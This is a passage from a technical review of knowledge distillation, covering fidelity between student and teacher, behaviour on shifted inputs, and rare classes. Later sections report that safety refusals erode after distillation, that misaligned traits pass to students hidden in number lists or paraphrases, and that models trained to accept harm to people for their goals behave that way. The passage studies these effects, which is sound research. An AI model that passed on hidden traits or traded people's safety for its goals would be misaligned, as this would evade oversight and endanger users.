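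In this case one perfect solution is known in advance, namely the teacher's own weights. Stanton and colleagues therefore started students part of the way there, with the weights

$$\theta_S = \lambda\,\theta_T + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_R$$

where $\theta_T$ are the trained teacher's weights and $\theta_R$ are random ones. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives an ordinary random start, and $\lambda = 1$ gives a finished copy. With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or less, the student still ended up with a poor match. At 0.375 the loss fell to its best possible value and agreement jumped to nearly 100%.

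The loss is like a landscape with many valleys. Training moves the student into a nearby valley, which is rarely the teacher's when the student starts from random weights. Starting students from the same random weights as the teacher didn't help. These students agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students with unrelated starting weights.

More varied images tell the student more about how the teacher behaves, but they also make the teacher's outputs harder to match. Combining the three changes gave the lowest agreement on training images, but higher agreement on test images than some milder changes gave.

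### How a student can beat its teacher

Self-distilled students are sometimes more accurate than their teachers. Lanzillotta and colleagues cite earlier gains of 0.20% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on CIFAR-100. A student that gave the teacher's answer on every input would have exactly the teacher's accuracy, so any improvement must come from inputs where the two disagree:

$$\text{acc}(S)-\text{acc}(T)=\mathbb{P}[S\text{ right},\,T\text{ wrong}]-\mathbb{P}[S\text{ wrong},\,T\text{ right}]$$

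The film review task has only two possible answers, so whenever the student and teacher disagree, one of them must be right. The student of the single network disagreed with its teacher on 13.5% of reviews and was one percentage point more accurate. It must therefore have corrected the teacher's answer on about 7.3% of reviews and made new mistakes on about 6.3%.

Stanton and colleagues saw the same effect when they added synthetic images to CIFAR-100. With few synthetic images, the ResNet-56 student was more accurate than its teacher, also a ResNet-56. As they added more, the student copied the teacher more closely and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, closer copying slightly improved the student's accuracy, because the ensemble was much more accurate than a single network.

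The reason the disagreements should favour the student is less obvious. One explanation is that soft targets may help simply by regularising the student, curbing overconfidence as label smoothing does. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) tested this in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, using a form of label smoothing that mixes the true labels with equal probabilities for every class. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, one teacher scored 63.9%, its students reached 64.4% at best, and networks trained with label smoothing reached 65.7%.

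That result doesn't hold everywhere. For a small language model trained on Shakespeare, the best distilled students predicted 58.3% of characters correctly, compared with 57.8% for label smoothing. Distillation helped much more than label smoothing in Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiments, described earlier. Regularisation seems to explain some of distillation's benefit, and how much depends on the task and the teacher.

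### How much of the agreement comes from distillation

Mason-Williams and colleagues also compared distilled students with control networks that had the teacher's architecture and starting weights but trained only on labels and saw the examples in a different order. On TinyImageNet, the control networks disagreed with the teacher on 15.3% of test images, and the distilled students disagreed on 15.1%. Nearly all of the students' 85% agreement with the teacher would therefore have occurred without distillation.

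This teacher had almost memorised its training images, so its probabilities for them were nearly the same as the labels. At a temperature of 1, the student could learn very little from them beyond the labels. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the teacher on randomly distorted images, it became less certain about its training data and more accurate on new images. Disagreement was then 19.6% for the twins and 13.6% for the distilled students.

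Most of the extra agreement was on inputs that the teacher got wrong. For the Shakespeare model, distillation raised agreement by up to 10 points where the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 points where it was right. Mason-Williams and colleagues warn that distillation could amplify a teacher's errors. Part of the imbalance arises because two competent models already agree on most inputs that the teacher gets right, which leaves little room for agreement to rise. The result is still good evidence that students pick up their teacher's particular mistakes.

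Copying the teacher's mistakes may do little harm overall. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) covers classifiers for jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student had a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the same student trained without a teacher, and the average reduction was more than half. The students inherited some errors, but distillation removed many more errors than it added.

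The distillation method also matters, sometimes in unexpected ways. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (Yaşar, 2026) compared methods on CIFAR-10 and found that students trained to match the teacher's activations ended up closer to its probabilities than students trained on its logits. Top-1 agreement was about the same for every pair of networks, so it did not indicate which students had gained accuracy.

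### Right answers by different reasoning

A student language model can reach the same answer as its teacher by different steps. Ramesh and colleagues therefore measured both how often the final answers to mathematics problems matched and how much the wording of the worked solutions overlapped, using the BLEU score described earlier for the overlap. The wording overlapped more after distillation than after ordinary fine-tuning. On two sets of simple arithmetic problems, small Qwen students gave the same answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher 89.1% and 94.5% of the time.

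However, students that followed the teacher more closely did not tend to perform better. Ramesh and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher was negative on all six sets of problems, and significant on two (−0.63 and −0.37). The correlation between performance and overlap in reasoning ranged from −0.25 to 0.01 and was never significant.

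BLEU is a crude measure of reasoning because it penalises a student for rewording a correct step. A second measure, based on the meaning of whole sentences, ranked the solutions almost identically, so wording alone probably doesn't explain the result. The more serious problem is that the correlations combine students of very different sizes, and size affects both how much a student gains and how often it agrees with the teacher. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that copying the teacher more closely would make any particular student worse.

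Another experiment suggests that a few extra points of agreement can make a student much more accurate. In *SRA*, Dou, He and colleagues (2026) took a Qwen student with 0.6 billion parameters that had already gone through on-policy distillation. It solved 48.4% of a sample of school arithmetic problems, while its teacher solved 88.7%. They then had the student write its solutions again, but replaced its next token with the teacher's whenever the two differed. The score rose to 80.1%. Across the models they tested, this replaced only about 14% of tokens, and fewer in the distilled students. The student had usually ranked the teacher's choice among its own most likely options, but not first.

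Measured agreement between language models also depends on whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) warns against relying on text written by the student. If the student gets stuck repeating a phrase, the teacher can easily predict its text, so the student's fidelity can seem to improve while its writing gets much worse. Measuring the student's loss on solutions written by the teacher avoids this problem.

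### Does closer copying make a student more accurate?

Unlike Stanton and colleagues, Lanzillotta and colleagues concluded that alignment with the teacher may drive most of the benefit of distillation on small datasets, although no student needed to match the teacher perfectly. In their experiments with reduced datasets, students whose agreement with the teacher increased more through distillation also gained more accuracy.

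The two studies conflict less than this suggests. When a student has a tenth of the teacher's data, the teacher is far more accurate than a student trained on labels alone could be, so copying the teacher more closely usually makes the student more accurate. The same was true of Stanton and colleagues' ensemble of three networks. When the student and teacher have the same architecture and data, adopting the teacher's answers doesn't improve the student's accuracy on average, and copying more closely mostly removes the benefit of regularisation.

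Higher accuracy may also cause higher agreement. The earlier table includes two students trained on a tenth of CIFAR-100, one on labels (35.4% accuracy) and one by distillation (60.8%). Because their teacher scores about 74%, the first student must agree with it on at least 10% of images and the second on at least 35%, whatever the cause of their accuracy. A control student distilled from a different teacher would help separate the two effects. Lanzillotta and colleagues advise caution about some of their fidelity results, because they hadn't tuned the training settings and had used the same image distortions for networks of every size.

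In both studies, more data didn't lead to a perfect copy. Lanzillotta and colleagues gave some CIFAR-10 students up to 20 times as much data as the teacher had. The students' agreement with the teacher on training images and on test images converged to a value below 100%, even when the student was larger than the teacher. Raising the temperature made students more accurate on new images but lowered their agreement with the teacher on the training images.

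### Which uses need a faithful copy

A company that wants a cheaper model to read handwritten postcodes needs accuracy, so it benefits if the student corrects some of the teacher's mistakes. But accuracy alone is a poor test when the developer wants to keep something else about the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers shouldn't treat a retained test score as the default evidence of successful distillation, and should also report what the student has lost that matters for its intended use.

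Calibration often matters too. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that when it is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. A doctor who uses a model to decide which scans to check by hand depends on its calibration, which can differ greatly between two equally accurate models. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that standard distillation transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. When Stanton and colleagues distilled ensembles, the student with the highest fidelity was not always the most accurate, but it was always the best calibrated. This benefit depends on the teacher being well calibrated, since a faithful copy of an overconfident model will be overconfident too.

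Student language models may lose some of the teacher's uncertainty because of how developers train them. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained students on biomedical questions with one sampled teacher answer per question. The students' own answers varied less than the teacher's, probably because one answer shows too little of the teacher's distribution. With five answers per question, the students' variability matched the teacher's more closely, but the match remained weak ($R^2$ rose from 0.07 to 0.14). The evidence is mixed, because in another of their experiments, where all the students trained on the same teacher outputs, variability was about the same in teacher and students. Small classifiers also largely kept their teacher's uncertainty.

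Fidelity matters most when an investigator studies the student to audit the teacher. Suppose a teacher gives dangerous advice on 2% of questions and a student agrees with it on 90% of questions. The student could give safe advice on every question where the teacher's advice was dangerous. It would then be a better product than the teacher, but an investigator who examined only the student would find nothing wrong. Investigators therefore have to check agreement on the kinds of question where the teacher might misbehave, even when they use the transparent students discussed in a later section. The student may still behave quite differently from the teacher on other kinds of input.

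## What does the student do on inputs outside the chosen distribution?

On inputs outside $D$, the student's outputs depend on its architecture, its starting weights and the details of its training. They may or may not resemble the teacher's, and a developer can't find out which by testing the student on fresh inputs from $D$.

### Many functions fit the same data

Suppose the teacher computes $T(x) = x^2$ and the student has to be a straight line. If $D$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the line with the smallest average squared error is $S(x) = x - 1/6$. If $D$ is uniform between 4 and 5, it is $S(x) = 9x - 20.17$.

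| Input | Teacher | Student distilled on 0 to 1 | Student distilled on 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.17 | −20.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −15.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | −11.17 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.83 | 15.83 |
| 5 | 25 | 4.83 | 24.83 |

Each student stays within 0.17 of the teacher in its own range and is badly wrong in the other one.

These students fail because a line is too simple to follow a curve. A more flexible student has a different problem. Suppose the distillation set contains only the inputs 0, 0.5 and 1, and the student can be any function of the form

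$$S_c(x) = x^2 + c\,x(x-0.5)(x-1)$$

The added term is zero at all three inputs, so the student matches the teacher exactly there whatever the value of $c$. At $x = 5$, the student gives 25 if $c = 0$, 115 if $c = 1$ and −65 if $c = -1$. Every value of $c$ fits the data equally well, so the value that training reaches depends on where it started and how it proceeded. A neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and usually far more freedom than this student to vary them without changing its outputs on the training data.

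D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare the situation to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. They retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models did equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behaved differently on stress tests. These models were trained without teachers, but students should have the same problem because soft targets add no new inputs.

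### How far agreement on D carries over

If the inputs in use differ from $D$ only in how common they are, agreement on $D$ still guarantees something. Let $e$ be the share of $D$ on which the student and teacher disagree, and let $U$ be the distribution of inputs in use. Suppose that no input is more than $r$ times as likely under $U$ as under $D$. Then

$$\sum_x U(x)\,\mathbb{1}[S(x)\neq T(x)] \;\le\; r\sum_x D(x)\,\mathbb{1}[S(x)\neq T(x)] \;=\; r\,e$$

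so the two models disagree on at most $re$ of the inputs in use. With $e$ at 1% and $r$ at 20, the bound is 20%.

The worst case can happen. Suppose 1% of the furniture shop's messages are about one model of bunk bed, and the student disagrees with the teacher on exactly those. If the manufacturer recalls the bed and such messages rise to 20% of the total, the student will disagree with the teacher on 20% of messages.

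The bound is useful only when $r$ is small. The ImageNet student described earlier disagreed with its single-network teacher on 14.5% of test images, so at $r = 7$ the bound exceeds 100%. If $D$ gives an input zero probability, $r$ is infinite and there is no bound. For a public chatbot, $r$ is also hard to estimate, because users can type anything and some look for inputs the developer didn't anticipate.

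### Tests on shifted data

*ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested distillation from 50-layer teachers to 18-layer students under two kinds of change. In a diversity shift, the new inputs have features that were absent from training. For example, a student might train on photographs and paintings, then classify sketches. In a correlation shift, the features are familiar but their relationship to the correct answer has changed. The bound can apply only to correlation shifts.

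| Dataset | What changed | Teacher | Student without distillation | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Visual style | 82.6% | 76.0% | 81.1% |
| OfficeHome | Visual style | 70.7% | 63.5% | 65.4% |
| DomainNet | Visual style | 38.8% | 34.4% | 37.5% |
| CelebA-Blond | Link between hair colour and gender | 84.7% | 83.9% | 84.6% |
| ColorMNIST | Link between colour and label | 11.9% | 11.0% | 12.9% |

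On average, distillation closed 2.5 points of a 4-point gap between the small network and the teacher, so some of the teacher's ability carried over to unfamiliar inputs. None of the 15 other distillation methods in the comparison had a higher average than ordinary soft targets. FitNets, which matches activations, averaged 51.0%, less than the 53.8% for students trained without a teacher.

In ColorMNIST's training images, a digit's colour usually indicates its label, but in the test images it usually indicates the wrong label. The task has only two labels, so the accuracies in the table imply that the teacher and the distilled student gave the same wrong answer on at least 75% of test images. The student copied the teacher fairly closely, but the teacher had learned the wrong rule.

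Language models can lose much more. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, 2026) reports that the gap between teacher and student grows substantially on shifted data. One student, with about 71 million parameters, learned to find answers in a passage of text. It scored 70.6 on questions like those it had trained on, 39.5 on questions about news articles and 28.2 on a third collection. Another student, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 82.0% accuracy to 52.3%, barely better than guessing, on a test in which shortcuts such as counting shared words fail. A student that classified reviews as positive or negative lost only about a point when the type of review changed, probably because words like "awful" mean much the same across types of review.

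Kannangara and Dutta then added reworded versions of each input to the distillation distribution. This raised the score on the third collection of questions from 28.2 to 51.9 and accuracy on the shortcut test from 52.3% to 61.0%. They also gave more weight to inputs on which the teacher's answer stayed the same after rewording, but this added only 1.6 points on average. However, the rewordings lowered the question-answering student's score on its original kind of question from 70.6 to 51.5.

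Students can also diverge from their teachers when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* cites tests of distilled models for computer code, in which researchers rewrote programs without changing what the programs do. They found behavioural differences of up to 62% between student and teacher that did not show up in accuracy scores.

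### Do the student and teacher use the same cues?

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, which shows only when the cues they rely on conflict. *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) defines a mechanism as a set of factors that determines a model's output however the other factors vary. If someone replaces the meadow behind a cow with a beach, a model that recognises cows by shape gives the same answer, while one that relies on the background gives a different one.

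To control the cues, they built images from three parts: a photograph, a picture of a garment, and a box of random pixels whose position could indicate the class. Any combination of the three could be informative, giving seven kinds of dataset. They trained teachers on each kind and distilled them into students with the same architecture, using each kind in turn as the distillation data. When the box indicated the class in both the teacher's training data and the distillation data, the student learned to use it almost perfectly and ignored the photograph. The teacher did the same, so the student had copied its mechanism. But students sometimes learned a cue that the teacher had never used. If the garment and the box both indicated the class in the distillation data, a teacher that used only the box still gave correct answers, and the student could learn from those answers to use the garment.

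A second experiment used strings of zeros and ones. The teacher had learned a hard rule, and Wu and colleagues varied how often an easy rule gave the same answer on the distillation data. If the two rules sometimes disagreed, the student eventually learned the hard one, but it took longer when disagreements were rarer. If they always agreed, the data didn't distinguish between them, and the student learned the easy rule and never the hard one.

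One possible remedy is Jacobian matching. The Jacobian, $J(x)$, lists how much each of a model's outputs changes when each part of the input changes slightly. The developer adds a penalty to the loss,

$$\lVert J_S(x) - J_T(x)\rVert^2$$

so that the student has to match the teacher's slope at each training input as well as its value. In the example with three inputs, this would be enough to identify the teacher. At $x = 0$ the student's slope differs from the teacher's by $0.5c$, so only $c = 0$ removes the penalty. A still more flexible student could match every value and slope at those points and diverge elsewhere, so the method reduces the freedom without eliminating it.

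Jacobian matching had a subtle effect in Wu and colleagues' image experiments. It lowered the KL divergence on test data when the teacher and student had trained on the same kind of data, but raised it when their data differed. It also made students less likely to learn cues that only the distillation data contained. In the string experiments, it helped students learn the hard rule faster, as long as some examples violated the easy rule.

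Wu and colleagues also tried contrastive training, which rewards the student when its internal representation of an image can be matched with the teacher's representation of that image and told apart from those of other images. This gave the lowest KL divergence of the three methods and made students rely less on the box. It also lowered accuracy by around 40%, although longer training might have reduced the drop. They warn against generalising from any of these results, which come from small artificial datasets.

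### Rare cases

Inputs that are rare within $D$ have a similar problem, because they contribute little to the average loss. Early evidence came from pruning. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed 90% of the weights from image-recognition networks, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But 637 of the 1,000 classes gained or lost significantly more accuracy than the average. The researchers then asked 85 people to describe images on which the pruned and original networks typically disagreed. About 44% of these images, compared with 9% of others, required a fine distinction, such as between two species of crab, and many showed several objects or had a doubtful label. The original networks classified only about 40% of these images correctly, so pruning mostly damaged abilities that were already weak.

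Distillation also affects some classes more than others. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, applied a similar test to 18-layer students and 50-layer teachers. The student's relative accuracy differed significantly from the teacher's on 314 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at a temperature of 2, and on 218 at a temperature of 5. Between the same two temperatures, the number of classes on which the student differed from an identical network trained without a teacher rose from 77 to 190. The test would flag about 50 classes by chance. Higher temperatures seem to have made the student's strengths and weaknesses more like the teacher's. On datasets with information about people's gender or race, moderately high temperatures also made students' predictions fairer, sometimes fairer than the teacher's.

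Distillation lowers accuracy on rare groups in some cases but not others. *Teacher's pet* (2021) reports that distilling a model of census data raised overall accuracy but lowered it for some small groups, including Black women. In *SiNGER* (2025), a small network that learned to identify species kept 65% of its teacher's accuracy on common classes (48.1% against 74.2%) and 53% on rare ones (32.2% against 61.2%).

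A compressed recommendation system can keep most of its overall performance and still do badly on unpopular items. Chen and Li (2026), in *Preserving rare-item recall under a storage budget*, measured how well compressed systems found relevant items among the least popular 80% of a catalogue. Distilled students kept between 56% and 102% of the teacher's performance on these items. One system, compressed without distillation, kept 94.6% of the teacher's overall ranking score but only 25.3% of its performance on unpopular items. Fidelity to the teacher was also an unreliable guide, because some systems found relevant items that the teacher had missed. Choosing the system that reproduced the largest share of the teacher's correct rare recommendations would have picked the wrong one in three of seven comparisons.

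### Refusals

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A student that starts as a finished chatbot already refuses them, but if the distillation data contains none, the loss does nothing to preserve this behaviour.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled Llama, Gemma and Qwen chatbots on 15,000 harmless instructions in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. Each student had 2 or 3 billion parameters and learned from a larger model in the same family. The researchers also varied the prompt template, the formatting around a message, using either plain text or a chat template, which adds markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. They tested every student in the chat format. The table shows the share of harmful requests that two of the students complied with, each on a different benchmark.

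| Teacher's format | Student's format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| Plain | Plain | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Chat | Plain | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Plain | Chat | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| Chat | Chat | 39.8% | 51.4% |

Budathoki and colleagues' results fit poorly with their conclusion that the student's template is the main cause of the damage. When only the student used the chat format, both models stayed within three points of where they had started. The large losses came when teacher and student both used it, and Llama also lost many refusals when both used plain text. Perhaps the students learned less when the teacher received its input in a different format, and so changed less in every respect.

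The teacher may not be essential to the damage either. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions in the chat format, Gemma complied with 53.2% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, slightly more than after distillation. Qwen's rate on HarmBench rose from 17.7% to 31.9% with fine-tuning and to 30.8% with distillation. Only Llama did much worse with a teacher, at 39.8% compared with 22.5%. For two of the three families, then, further training on harmless text seems to explain most of the loss. (A teacher's own attitude to harm can also pass to a student through answers to unrelated questions, as Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found; the next section takes this up.)

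Budathoki and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each network's refusal direction before and after distillation. The refusal direction is the direction in which activations for harmful requests differ on average from those for harmless ones, and cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. After distillation in the chat format, the similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. After distillation in plain text, it was at least 0.97 for all three. Changes in the refusal direction can't fully explain the increase in compliance, because Llama's compliance on HarmBench more than doubled after distillation in plain text, while its refusal direction hardly changed.

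Including refusals in the distillation data can make the student less safe, though it seems an obvious remedy. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three students on the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages that were meant to draw out unsafe answers. They tested the students on a separate collection of such prompts, on which the teacher gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time.

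| Student | Before | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The share of unsafe answers rose for all three models, though the increase for Llama wasn't statistically significant. The most likely cause is the content of the teacher's replies. About a third of them were careful, partly helpful answers on sensitive subjects rather than plain refusals. A student can easily learn to be helpful on such subjects without learning where the teacher stops. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues kept only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been at the start, and Gemma's decline in safety shrank by roughly half.

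The test also included Swahili and Javanese, which were not in the distillation data. After training on the full set, Qwen wrote fewer incoherent replies in these languages but more unsafe ones. Llama's rate of unsafe replies fell by about three percentage points. The two students had the same teacher and the same distillation data, so the difference must come from the models, including what each had learned of the languages before distillation.

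Training on refusals also made the models worse at school arithmetic problems, an unrelated task. Llama's score fell from 70.4% to 62.6%, Gemma's from 60.6% to 53.0% and Qwen's from 92.1% to 87.5%. Removing the partly helpful answers did little to restore the scores. A later section covers deliberate attempts to cause such losses in dangerous abilities.

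## Which unintended traits pass from teacher to student?

A student can acquire a trait from its teacher even when nobody can find that trait in the distillation data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues used a system prompt (an instruction that applies to a whole conversation) to tell a language model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. After they fine-tuned a second copy on those lists, it named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

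### Numbers, code and paraphrases

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure, here with cats:

1. Tell the teacher that it loves cats, and ask it to continue a list such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without mentioning cats.
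4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

Cloud and colleagues also trained students on computer code and step-by-step mathematics. The effect was strongest with numbers, and with code and mathematics it varied a lot depending on which animal the teacher preferred. Harmful traits passed to students as well as harmless preferences. Teachers fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned passed on their misalignment through lists of numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

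Two controls helped locate the signal. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's replies, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order and their match with the prompts. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), this sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The other control used a teacher and student from different models, and the trait mostly failed to pass.

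Gisler and colleagues found that ordinary prose can carry a trait too. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. Another model scored each paraphrase for fidelity, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words linked to the animal. Students trained on these paraphrases named dolphins 19 points more often, and eagles 11 points more often, than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. Elephants and wolves gained only two or three points, and the change for owls was not significant. The effect for dolphins was almost as large (18 points) when the original sentences insulted dolphins. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so frequent mentions of dolphins can't explain the result.

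### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, training a student to match its teacher on any inputs makes it more like the teacher in other ways. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the core of the argument as a formula.

Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the outputs used for distillation, this time with respect to the weights rather than the input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. One small gradient step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

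$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

$$\Delta_T^\top \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait in a single gradient step on some loss, such as one that rewards naming owls. Its change $\Delta_T$ points in the direction that lowers this loss, so the student's step also lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, even if the inputs used for distillation have nothing to do with owls.

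A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why the starting point matters. Its score for owls is $a+b$, and its output on number prompts is $a$. Both weights start at 0, and training on owls raises each to 0.1, so the teacher's owl score is 0.2. A student that also starts with both weights at 0 learns to match the teacher's output on number prompts. This raises its $a$ to 0.1, and so its owl score to 0.1, half the teacher's. If the student started with $a = 0.3$ instead, matching the teacher would lower $a$ to 0.1, and its owl score would fall.

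The theorem requires that the teacher and student have the same initial parameters, that the changes to them are small, and that the outputs respond to the teacher's change. If $J\Delta_T = 0$, the outputs don't respond and nothing transfers. The theorem covers only one training step by the student, and it doesn't rule out transfer between models with different initial parameters.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the mechanism lasts through ordinary training. It uses another of Cloud and colleagues' designs, a digit classifier with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student had the same starting weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits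 correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

The student's updates pointed only very slightly towards better digit recognition (their average cosine similarity with that direction was 0.0075), but they did so on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from every update, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still matched the extra outputs just as well. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that using more extra outputs transfers more of the ability, and that random noise works better than real images.

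Traits don't always pass to a student that starts from the same network as its teacher. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing while still classifying digits normally. Students started from the same initial network as the teacher and were trained to match only the teacher's outputs for digits. A narrow network picked up 41% of the teacher's rate of confusion, and convolutional networks picked up almost none. In their digit experiments, transfer also declined once training had moved the teacher far from the shared start.

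### How numbers carry a preference

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect in language models to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They measured the average shift that an instruction such as "You love cats" caused in the teacher's activations, then the shift that fine-tuning on numbers the teacher wrote caused in the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred.

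The vector changes which animal the model names and, as a side effect, which numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can reproduce that side effect by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference. In a different model, a preference for cats has different side effects, so the numbers are weak evidence of that preference. Preferences for some animals never transferred because even adding their vectors directly to the model didn't change its favourite animal.

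Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and found that transfer disappeared with too few or too many added weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Transfer also disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model, so LoRA is not essential, though it may make the effect easier to produce.

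The form of the signal seems to vary between models. Tang and colleagues replaced a biased teacher's lists with random numbers that matched the teacher's only in frequency. In Pythia models, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, which is hard to reconcile with the shuffling result in GPT-4.1 nano. In four models from OLMo, another open family, they produced 5% to 36%.

### Transfer without a shared starting model

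*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must share a starting point, because the student needs the same internal structures that link a bias to a pattern of numbers. Tang and colleagues tested this by training thousands of students on number lists from teachers that differed from the students in various ways. They counted a student as affected only if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

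| Relationship between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

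All of these counts were far above chance, so a shared start is not necessary. But without it, most students were not measurably affected, and the typical increase was small. The largest increases between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the student's general language ability had declined.

Traits passed between different models more easily with on-policy distillation. A teacher's preference for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, although the students' text never mentioned bears. However, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token, including "bear". In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced transfer, and almost none remained when Pythia-160M taught a larger Pythia model. Much of the signal was therefore explicit in the probabilities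 of animal names, which a reader of the text could not see.

### Three explanations and the tests that separate them

Ordinary replies contain more than numbers do, so a trait has more ways to pass through them. The filter may have missed mild examples of the trait. The replies may carry statistical traces that affect only a student with similar weights. Or the student may infer from the general style of the replies what sort of assistant writes this way, and adopt the rest of that persona, including behaviour that the data never shows. The three explanations predict different results:

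| Explanation | Student from another model family | Deleting the relevant examples | Rewriting by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed content | Trait passes | Trait fades | Trait passes if the meaning survives |
| Traces tied to shared weights | Little passes | Little effect | Trait fades |
| Inferred persona | Trait passes | Little effect | Trait weakens if the style changes |

The best test for traces tied to shared weights is to train students from different model families on the same text. To tell whether a trait comes from overlooked content or from a persona the student infers, researchers can compare the effects of deleting a suspicious set of prompts and having a different teacher answer them. If the trait comes only from those examples, both changes should remove it. If the remaining replies suggest the same persona, deleting the prompts should have little effect, while the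 new answers may give the student evidence against that persona.

### Imprinting through correct answers

Tang and Yen ran the cross-family test on decisions about human safety. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid that risk. ManagerBench, a separate test, has a model choose between its operational goal and avoiding harm. The original model avoided harm in 51% of cases, the harm-accepting version in 25% and the harm-avoiding version in 56%.

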